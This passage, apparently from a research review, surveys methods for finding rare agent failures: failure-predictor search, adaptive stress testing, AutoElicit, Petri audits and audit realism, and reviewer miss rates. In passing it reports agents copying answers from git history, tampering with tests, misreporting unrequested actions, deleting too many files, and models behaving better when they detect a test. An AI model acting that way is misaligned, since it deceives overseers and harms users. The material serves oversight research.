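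The differences in the second row were not significant. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "failure" would have scored about 75 percent, better than any group did.

The clips are more encouraging than the scores for finding hidden failures. In both tasks, random runs and critical states never showed the room that the questions were about, while the exploration clips included several examples. If a room makes up a quarter of the reachable states, ten random starting points will miss it only about 6 percent of the time.

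But this was a tiny world, and Frost and colleagues wrote the exploration policy by hand so that it covered the rooms evenly. In a larger world, evenly spread starting points would miss rare failures, just as random samples of a log do. Covering situations evenly also doesn't search for the ones where the agent fails.

### Changing the state or the action

Instead of moving the agent somewhere new, one can change a single situation and see whether the agent's choice changes too. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for the video game Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens. For a screen where the agent picks action $a$, their program looks for the smallest change that would make it pick $a'$:

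$$\min_z \lVert z - z_s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{b} \pi(b \mid z) = a',$$

where $z_s$ is a compressed representation of the original screen and $z$ is the altered one. A neural network then draws the altered screen.

They tested the method on two agents, one of which could not see its own ship because they had masked that part of its input. After long training, this agent scored almost as well as the normal one, and people could not reliably tell the two apart by watching them play. In the altered screens for the flawed agent, however, the ship never moved, because its position had no effect on what the agent did.

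Thirty people who were not machine-learning experts watched video of both agents playing. Of these, 57 percent correctly said which agent had a malfunction, but none identified the specific flaw. After they studied ten sets of images for each agent, 90 percent knew which agent had the malfunction and 60 percent could name the flaw.

Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each original screen, the program searched 25 million logged frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. This group's success rate fell from 63 to 47 percent, though the drop was not significant. Even in a log that large, the most similar frame often had aliens missing or the ship in a different place, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. Both groups had the same tutorial and a second chance to answer, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the first group's improvement.

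*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) changes the agent's actions instead. It takes the last five actions before a highway crash and looks for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. It found one for 89 percent of 247 crashes. Changing only the action that HIGHLIGHTS rated most important, where the agent estimated that the most was at stake, prevented the crash in 23 percent of cases. Changing the action the agent was least certain about prevented it in 53 percent. So on this highway, HIGHLIGHTS often did not identify the right moment to intervene.

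People learned little from these sequences. Sixty online participants studied ten crashes with explanations and then diagnosed nine new ones without help. Those who had seen the alternative actions identified the action to change 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.2 percent for the comparison group. They named a correction that worked in 17.0 percent of cases, compared with 18.5 percent for the comparison group. Yet those who had seen the alternative actions found their explanations significantly more useful and felt significantly more confident than the comparison group did.

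Several differences between the two studies could explain why one kind of explanation helped and the other did not.

| | Olson and colleagues | *ACTER* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent is flawed, and what can't it see? | Which action caused this new crash, and what would have prevented it? |
| Cause of the problem | The same in every example | Can differ from crash to crash |
| Participants | Non-experts, with a facilitator | Non-experts, online |
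| Display | Original screen, altered screen and highlighted differences, with a chart of the person's answers at the end | Crash with the action to change and its replacement |
| Comparison | The same people before the explanation, and a group with real frames | A group told which action to change, but not what to replace it with |

Expertise is unlikely to explain the difference, because neither study used experts. The task seems more important. In Space Invaders, every altered screen gave evidence about the same permanent flaw, and people had only four objects to choose from. Someone who misread a few screens could still get the right answer from the rest. In *ACTER*, knowing that one car should have slowed down doesn't reveal what another car should have done in different traffic. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that reasoning about long chains of events was too hard.

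The display probably helped as well. After 20 sets of images, Olson and colleagues showed each person a chart of how often that person had said each agent was paying attention to the aliens, bullets, ship and barriers. Several participants said they had based their decision on the chart. Reviewers of any agent could keep a similar tally with very little effort.

The split is less sharp than it looks because the control group in *ACTER* also received explanations, which pointed to the action that mattered. The study shows that adding the replacement action didn't help, but not whether either explanation was better than none.

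*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a similar tool for language-model agents. A developer can rewind a team of agents, edit a message and let them continue. Six people each diagnosed two failed runs, one with these features and one by reading the log. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good either way, although five of the six preferred the editing tool. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Eight other people tried to steer a failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked or the agents had just behaved differently the second time. Canale and Soulis repeated the original action as a control to distinguish between these possibilities.

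### Where the right question comes from

People can only ask about what they already suspect, and ASQ-IT must also have a predicate for it. Some participants thought the car's speed might be the trigger, but the menus had no option for speed. The highway version allows about 30,000 queries, and a computer could run them all in roughly 11 hours, but nobody could watch all the results, so someone would still have to choose which ones to show.

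One reply is that reviewers don't need to start with a suspicion, because a first set of automatically chosen clips can give them one. Amitai and colleagues imagine people beginning with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression, then using queries to investigate whatever seems odd.

Their own study offers a little support. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users suggested the exact trigger in the second task, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. But this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$ by Fisher's exact test), and both groups had just seen the same two clips, which the researchers had picked. The HIGHLIGHTS users also based their guesses on the options from the first task, at least some of which combined a lane with the position of another car. This helped them because the real trigger had the same form, but it would have misled them if the trigger had been the car's speed.

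The results of a query can also suggest the next one. Two ASQ-IT users worked out the exact trigger only during the third task. One of them first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and needed nine queries and 72 videos to notice the real pattern.

Work on language-model agents provides better evidence, though not from controlled experiments. An unusual cluster on Hodoscope's map led people to discover that agents were copying answers from the git history in Commit0, without needing to suspect it first. Min and colleagues had a language model look for undesirable behavior in 20,000 sessions before they built their catalog of searches. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts before settling on a question. They suggest including successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut, and starting with a broad query such as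 "identify any errors".

The first set of clips still has to contain a hint of the problem. If HIGHLIGHTS overlooks a danger because the agent doesn't recognize it, reviewers are unlikely to ask about it after watching the clips. Adding a few random runs and a few from unfamiliar states would make the first set less dependent on the agent's judgment. No study here has compared clips followed by queries with clips alone or queries alone, using the same total number of videos.

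## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Frost and colleagues spread their starting points evenly, whether or not the agent had trouble there. A search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose which situation to try next, so that more of the new runs end in failure.

Searching can find failures in far fewer episodes than random sampling. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 random episodes, and their search needed 33 episodes on average to make it fall.

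### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drives a simulated car and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a humanoid body upright and fails if it falls. The tester controls only the start condition $x$, which is the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose.

The method relies on a *failure predictor* $f(x)$, a neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from $x$. Computing $f(x)$ takes almost no time compared with running the agent. The search repeats these steps until the agent fails:

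1. Draw $n$ start conditions at random from the ordinary distribution (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses).
2. Compute $f(x)$ for each of them and pick the highest.
3. Run the agent from that condition.

Drawing new conditions for each run keeps the search from getting stuck on one that the predictor has mistakenly scored highest. If the predictor made no mistakes, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous condition.

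The predictor learns which conditions are dangerous from examples of failures. The fully trained humanoid provides too few, since it would fall only two or three times in 300,000 episodes. Earlier versions fell far more often, and their episodes were already logged, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on roughly the last 200,000 training episodes. They left out the earliest episodes, in which the agents failed very frequently. The predictor also takes as input a number $\theta$ that indicates how far the agent's training had progressed at the time.

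In the ideal case, the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g(x)$ is how dangerous the start condition is and $h(\theta)$ is how failure-prone that version of the agent is. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, the same number of episodes contains 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may misjudge $h$ for the finished agent, but this does no harm, because $h$ is the same for every start condition and doesn't affect which one ranks highest.

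The table shows the average number of episodes until the first failure. Each cell gives the median of five agents, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

| Agent | Search with predictor | Random testing | Replaying old failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | found none |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

The time saving is smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, training took 70 minutes and the search took 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. For the car, training and search together took about 6 minutes, compared with 2.7 hours.

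The search could not have done much better with 10,000 candidate poses. If a random pose leads to a fall once in 110,000 episodes, the chance that any of 10,000 random poses would lead to one is at most 1 in 11. A fall would therefore take at least 11 episodes on average, no matter how the tester chose among the poses. The search needed 173 episodes with 1,000 candidates, 33 with 10,000, and 11 with 100,000.

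An obvious alternative, shown in the last column of the table, is to rerun the agent from every start condition that caused a failure during training, beginning with the most recent. This takes very little programming and often beats random testing. But an agent can learn to handle the particular conditions it trained on and still fail in others like them. For one of the five humanoids, the old conditions produced no falls, and the tester had to go back to random testing. The driving agents had trained on unusually difficult tracks, so fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could come up in the test, and none of these caused another crash. Overseers who only rerun past failures could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had fixed the agent.

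The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. A coding agent might well violate this assumption. Its early versions may fail because they can't repair difficult bugs, while the finished version is skilled enough to tamper with the tests. A predictor trained on the early failures would direct overseers to difficult bugs, but the agent may cheat on other tasks. The training log would also record each case of tampering as a success, so the predictor could not learn from those cases. The two simulators detect every crash and fall automatically, so they are an easier setting than most overseers face.

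### Estimating the failure rate as well

A search finds failures far more often than they occur, so its results need inverse-probability weights before they can provide a failure rate. The weights require a known chance of running each condition. For this purpose, Uesato and colleagues stop picking the highest score. They draw a condition from the ordinary distribution $p(x)$, run it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise discard it and draw again. The conditions they run then follow the distribution

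$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

If $f(x)$ is 0.04, the tester runs one in five such conditions, and if it is 0.0001, one in a hundred. A failure counts as 5 in the first case and 100 in the second. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \bar{Z} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of runs, and $\bar{Z}$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many ordinary conditions, which the tester can compute without running the agent.

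The square root is the same as in Liu's rule for choosing which videos to review. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$. Intuitively, the tester learns most from conditions whose outcomes are least predictable, and when failures are rare, $\sqrt{f(x)}$ is close to the standard deviation of the outcome.

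Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed for a 95 percent chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three. For the driving agent, their estimator needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their estimator needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000.

The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as $f(x)$ is never zero where the agent can fail. But if $f$ is much too low for the conditions that cause some kind of failure, the tester will rarely run them, and the estimate will usually be too low. This danger is smaller here because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the failure probability, and because Uesato and colleagues designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data.

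They also suggest running random tests in parallel. If these turn up several failures, the tester uses the ordinary estimate, and otherwise the weighted one. This at most doubles the number of runs. It protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but if random testing finds no failures, the tester still has to trust the predictor.

Better estimates also help developers decide which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. The failure rate went up and down during training, so the newest version is not always the safest. In random testing, 36 of the versions never failed during the evaluation, so developers could not choose among them. The weighted estimates led to a version that failed less than a third as often.

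### Following near misses

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have developed many other search methods. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) groups them by whether they aim to find any failure at all (*falsification*), find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. "Black-box" means that the tester runs the system without using knowledge of its inner workings. In most of these methods, the tester controls not only the start condition but also *disturbances* throughout the run, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements.

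Nearly all of these methods need a score for runs that don't fail. A common choice is the *miss distance*, which is how close the car came to the pedestrian. The *cross-entropy method* uses such a score to find a distribution of disturbances that often leads to failure. For a car approaching a crosswalk, it might go like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 pedestrians who walk at ordinary speeds.
2. Keep the 100 runs in which the car came closest, perhaps within 6 meters.
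3. Adjust the distribution to make pedestrians like those 100 more likely, and simulate 1,000 more.
4. Repeat. The cutoff might fall to 3 meters, then 1 meter, until many of the runs end in a collision.

The tester can then reweight these collisions to estimate how often ordinary pedestrians would be hit. *Multilevel splitting* moves toward failure in similar stages and multiplies their probabilities. If one run in ten comes within 6 meters, one in ten of those comes within 3 meters, and so on, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. The tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten.

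*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second program to choose the disturbances $x_t$, and reward it as follows:

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the miss distance and $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program earns more for a likely sequence of events than for a bizarre one. A pedestrian who steps off the curb at a normal pace costs it little, and one who suddenly leaps sideways costs it a lot.

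Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. Random simulation found none with the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, every aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and the system told all of them to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

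This becomes much harder when the tester knows only whether a run failed. If 1,000 pedestrians all cross safely, a yes-or-no signal gives every run the same score, so the tester can't pick out the tenth that came closest to failure and learn from them. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their method with the cross-entropy method. It would take far more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough falls. But their simulator detects falls by measuring the height of the humanoid's head, so a tester could have used the lowest height in each run as a score. It is unclear how well the cross-entropy method would have worked with that score.

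In adaptive stress testing, the reward for likely events can even lead the search away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a program that never reaches a collision may learn to make pedestrians behave normally. They used Go-Explore, which first builds and extends a tree of the sequences it has tried. Go-Explore found collisions without using a miss distance in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods failed.

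The table compares these methods by what they look for and what they need.

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs besides a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | Start conditions from which the agent is likely to fail | A log of failures by earlier versions |
| Cross-entropy method | A distribution of disturbances that often causes failures | A score for near misses |
| Adaptive stress testing | The most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure | Probabilities for the disturbances, and preferably a miss distance |
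| Go-Explore version of stress testing | The same | Probabilities for the disturbances |

None of these rows fits a coding agent well. It is hard to measure how close the agent came to a failure such as deleting a customer's files, and nobody has a reliable probability for each instruction a user might type.

### Many copies of one failure

A successful search tends to find the same failure repeatedly, because whatever led to the first one will score highly the next time. Suppose a car crashes half the time on tracks with a hairpin bend and one time in a hundred on tracks with a tunnel, and each kind makes up 1 percent of all tracks. If the tester always runs the most dangerous of 1,000 random tracks, that track will almost certainly have a hairpin, because the chance that a batch contains none is only about 1 in 23,000. Reviewers would see many hairpin crashes and probably never learn about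 the tunnel crashes.

The square-root rule does much better here, although it is meant for estimating failure rates. If the predictor is correct and the crash probability on all other tracks is one in a million, about 11 percent of the runs are on tracks with a tunnel. Finding the first tunnel crash then takes about 900 runs on average, compared with 10,000 for random testing. Overseers who want to find several failure modes may therefore prefer this rule even if they don't need a failure rate.

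Counting several failures from the same encounter can also distort a comparison between two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not, and then for the opposite. Their program kept the ten best flight paths from each encounter. It found 28 paths in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed, so TCAS had 39 percent more. But the 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22, so TCAS had more than twice as many when counted by encounter.

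One remedy is to reward the search for finding something new. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had a simulated car approach pedestrians at a crosswalk. In most of the failures that ordinary stress testing found in one scenario, the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. They therefore gave the search a bonus for each failure, in proportion to its average distance from the failures it had already found:

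$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau, \tau_i), \qquad D(\tau, \tau_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert c_j - c_j^{(i)} \rVert.$$

Here $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_\mu$ are earlier failures and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. To compute $D$, the program cuts each path into $n$ segments and measures the distances between the centers of corresponding segments.

They also dealt with failures that no driver could have avoided. In a separate experiment, the search earned the full reward only if the car had broken formal driving rules before the collision. The car was not at fault in most collisions found with the original reward, but with the new one it had always broken the rules at some point, in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

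Rewarding distance between paths does not guarantee different failure modes. A pedestrian coming from the left and one coming from the right follow very different paths, but the car may fail to detect either because of the same faulty sensor. Two nearly identical paths could also end in a crash for different reasons. The alternative is to let the search produce near-duplicate failures and group them by cause afterward, as Lee and colleagues did by hand with their 18 two-aircraft failures. Grouping gives reviewers a shorter list, but it can't add failure modes the search never reached.

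A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. After 300 random runs without a failure, overseers can put an upper limit on the failure rate. They can't do this after an unsuccessful search unless the tester knows how the search chose each run. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes measures of *coverage* for such cases. One is the size of the largest region of possible disturbances that contains no test. It shows whether the search has missed a whole kind of situation. However, in a space with many dimensions, this measure is difficult to compute and every set of tests leaves large gaps.

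### Harm from harmless instructions

Language-model agents rarely have a miss distance, but another language model can read a run and describe in words how close the agent came to doing harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build AutoElicit, which searches for harmless instructions that lead an agent to do something unsafe that the user didn't want. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

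In one example, the user asked for a new account with restricted remote access. When given a slightly reworded version of this request, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

AutoElicit has two stages. In the first, a language model reads an ordinary task from the benchmark OSWorld and a description of the screen. It proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and a small change to the task's instruction that would make the harm more likely. Three other models score each proposal. They check, among other things, that a real user might write the instruction, that it has a safe interpretation, and that it doesn't ask for the harm. The first model revises its proposals in response, and the program keeps those that score well enough, called *seeds*. This stage produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks and cost a few hundred dollars.

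In the second stage, the agent carries out the altered instruction. One model summarizes the run step by step from the screenshots, and another judges whether the agent did something harmful and how severe it was. If the agent behaved safely, a model reads this analysis and rewrites the instruction, which must pass the same realism checks before the agent tries it. The program stops working on a seed after ten rounds.

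The table shows the share of seeds that led to harm, according to the automated judge, when GPT-5 did the rewriting.

| Agent | Tasks within the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (60 seeds of each kind) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and OpenAI's Operator agent, these figures include only tasks that the same agent had tried five times in the original wording without doing harm. The judge rated the harm as high or critical for about 10 percent of Haiku's seeds.

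The filter is fairly weak, because five safe runs are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45 percent, and the search has up to ten tries per seed. If an agent did harm in 10 percent of runs regardless of the wording, it would pass the filter 59 percent of the time, and the search would succeed by chance 65 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues found that 69 to 86 percent of the successes came after at least one rewrite, but luck could also produce successes on later tries. Running the first version of each instruction ten times would separate the effect of rewriting from luck.

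Other results suggest that the wording does matter. AutoElicit did much better than two methods that Jones and colleagues adapted from earlier work. They also tested 117 of the successful instructions, all verified by people, three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 54 percent of the instructions led to harm at least once. Even the most robust agent therefore caused harm in more than 11 percent of runs, so the instructions' success with Haiku and Opus was not just chance.

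Three researchers checked the judge's verdicts by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5 percent of the runs they examined that the judge had flagged as harmful, counting a verdict as correct only if the judge had also understood the user's intent and the agent's reasoning. This figure is the share of flagged runs that were harmful, although Jones and colleagues call it a true-positive rate, which normally means the share of harmful runs that were flagged. The researchers also agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 runs that it had passed.

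Human checks matter most where the judge reports the most severe results. Jones and colleagues repeated the search on Opus with the 30 operating-system seeds that had led Haiku to do the most harm. The judge counted 93 percent as successes, but people confirmed only 57 percent. Across several applications, the figures were 90 and 80 percent. A reviewer who received these results would still have to dismiss many false alarms, though far fewer than in most logs.

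The search also produced many similar instructions. A language model sorted 437 successful instructions for Haiku into 99 categories and then into 29 clusters, or about 15 instructions per cluster. For Opus, 87 instructions formed 13 clusters. In one recurring pattern, the user asks vaguely for a cleanup and the agent deletes too much. If the clusters are accurate, a reviewer could see every pattern the search found for Haiku by reading two runs from each cluster, 58 in all.

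To get more variety, AutoElicit prompts the model for several different seeds at once instead of prompting it for one seed many times. Jones and colleagues confirmed that this produces a wider range of seeds. But a language model still has to propose each harm, and it works from a list of common ones. The search is good at finding new situations that lead to a familiar kind of harm, but probably worse at finding a kind of harm that nobody has described.

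### Auditors that write the whole scenario

AutoElicit changes a few words of a task and runs the agent on a real desktop, whereas Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, makes up the entire situation. In the process described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test, and an *auditor* model turns it into a scenario. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on a fixed list of traits, such as deception. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Petri flags transcripts with risky results for people to review.

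The auditor invents the tool results, so nothing the target does reaches the outside world. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted its murder tip in Petri, no police department would have received it.

*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) expanded its collection of seed instructions from 111 to 181. Anthropic ran each one on every target model with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and had three judges score each transcript. Grok 4, a model from 2025, stood out in the scores for deceiving users. The researchers had to read its transcripts to discover a recurring pattern in which the model did something nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when the user asked about it.

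Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A model's average score for deception depends on how many of the 181 instructions give it a chance to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. Adding 50 more such instructions would raise the score even if the model stayed the same.

The seed instructions also limit what Petri can find. Anthropic advises people writing them to think broadly, read other safety research and draw on real incidents. A seed instruction gives an auditor more freedom than a query about a suspected failure, because one sentence can lead to very different scenarios, but the person writing it still needs some idea of what might go wrong. Anthropic has since connected Petri to another of its tools, Bloom, which it describes as assessing particular behaviors more deeply, while Petri covers a wider range. Overseers could use Petri to discover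 that a model misreports its actions, for example, and Bloom to study when it does so.

The target model may also recognize that a scenario is made up and behave better than it would in real use, so the audit would miss failures. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote many of the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends any implausible message back to the auditor for revision before the target sees it. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 47.3 percent.

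After the changes, however, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and judged that this was probably because some models overlooked the opportunities for bad behavior, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A more realistic scenario may therefore need more runs to reveal the same failure.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism by showing a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real, so 50 percent would mean it can't tell them apart. In five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to tamper with an impossible test, Petri's win rate was 4.6 percent. It rose to 32.8 percent when the auditor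 could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic ones, but the result comes from 50 audits per setup with one kind of temptation. The judge could still tell that most of the audits were tests, and a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

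According to Meridian Labs, a newer add-on called Dish runs the target inside the real software that surrounds it in use, such as Claude Code, with that software's actual prompt and tools. The auditor plays only the user. This is less safe than inventing tool results, so the tester has to make sure that the real tools can't reach anything important.

### Are the failures realistic?

A tester with enough freedom to choose the circumstances can make almost any agent fail, for example by having another car swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment. A developer who receives a list of failures from a search may therefore object that none of them would happen in practice.

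Restricting the search to ordinary situations answers much of this objection. Uesato and colleagues draw their candidate start conditions from the same distribution as in random testing, so every failure they find could also have occurred in random testing. The number of candidates $n$ also limits how far the search can stray from typical conditions. With $n = 1{,}000$, the runs can fail at most 1,000 times as often as random ones. A tester of language-model agents could similarly draw candidate instructions from real traffic, as Williams and colleagues do for random sampling. But the search would then miss failures that appear when the agent gets a new tool or a new group of users, whereas AutoElicit and Petri can generate such cases.

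When a search generates events, it can also report how likely they are. Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each simulated flight. Among the three-aircraft encounters, the density was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for an example of the contradictory messages and about $10^{-16}$ for one in which an aircraft was trapped between two others. These densities help engineers decide which case to look at first, though they are not probabilities.

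The ranking is only as accurate as the model of the world used to produce it. Aviation experts would expect some of the failures to be even rarer in reality than in the simulator. In several, one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended toward another just before they passed. The simulator left out the warning about nearby traffic that real pilots receive before that point. Making ACAS X react earlier in such cases would cause more unnecessary alarms in ordinary flights, so fixing a very rare failure could make the system worse overall.

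Nobody has a comparable density for instructions in plain language, so people or other models have to judge how realistic they are. People are probably better at this for now. Kissane and colleagues found that a model judge sometimes confidently classified real conversations, especially harmful ones, as tests. If overseers used such a judge to discard unrealistic scenarios, they might throw out the situations that matter. High-stakes scenarios are also hard to make convincing. When the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate was close to zero with real prompts and tools alone, and only 19.3 percent after the researchers also rewrote the scenario.

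The objection that a failure is rare is weaker than the objection that it is unrealistic. If one instruction in a million leads an agent to delete the wrong files, and the agent handles ten million instructions a day, it deletes the wrong files about ten times a day. A search also does not have to measure how common a failure is, because overseers can do that afterwards. Once it has shown that vague cleanup requests lead to excessive deletions, overseers can find cleanup requests in their logs, read a random sample of those runs, and count how often the agent deleted too much.

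## What a reviewer finds within a fixed budget

Random samples, ranked lists and searches all end with a person reading a trajectory, and that person may overlook the failure in it. The rate at which reviewers find failures is therefore

$$\text{failures found per hour} = \frac{q \times h}{c},$$

where $q$ is the share of the items shown that contain a failure, $h$ is the chance that the reviewer recognizes it, and $c$ is the number of hours per item.

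A selection method can change the share of reviewed runs that contain a failure, the fraction of those failures the reviewer recognizes, and the time each run takes to review. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's runs contain a failure, and a reviewer who reads random runs spends half an hour on each and recognizes 60 percent of the failures. The reviewer then finds an average of one failure every 83 hours. Now suppose an automated judge raises the share of failures to 15 percent and marks the suspicious steps, so that the reviewer needs 20 minutes per run and recognizes 80 percent. The average is now one failure every 2.8 hours. The higher share of failures accounts for a factor of 15, and better recognition and faster reading together account for another factor of 2. Pisupati and colleagues had people check only trajectories that a judge had flagged, because in the others they would have had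 to look for errors from scratch.

Improving one term can also worsen another. Filtering for long conversations raises the share of failures, but those conversations take longer to read. Comparing agents may turn up a failure that reviewers don't recognize, such as a git-history command that looks like routine work.

The formula counts individual failures, so 20 doctored tests count as 20 failures even if they share one failure mode. Overseers who want to find hidden failure modes can instead define $q$ as the share of items with a mode they have not yet seen. This share drops after each discovery.

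### Why people miss rare failures

Much of what researchers know about $h$ comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag X-ray. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In their artificial baggage task, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

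Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spreading them over nine months to keep cancer at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Prevalence was not the only difference, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced the misses there.

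Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of missed targets, low *sensitivity* and a strict *criterion*. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Experts and novices did not differ reliably. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the average is probably too high.

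The mammography figures fit this account only partly. False alarms were 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic, which was not a significant difference. Under the usual model with two bell curves, a stricter criterion that lowered false alarms by that much would have raised misses from 12 percent to only about 17 percent. With 50 cancers, the rest of the increase in misses could be chance, but the radiologists may also have looked less carefully in the clinic. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that such lapses happen because people's attention drifts more often when there is seldom anything to find.

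Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and many failure modes are rarer than that. Players of a baggage-screening game found 27 percent of items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, but 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. All of these items appeared in the same stream of bags, so how often each kind of item appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall.

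It is uncertain how far this applies to agents' logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. But a gun in an X-ray is visible at a glance, while a reviewer may have to connect step 3 of a log with step 30. A long log also isn't divided into separate trials that each need a yes-or-no answer. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* used a search task without such trials and found that the rate of targets had no effect on false alarms.

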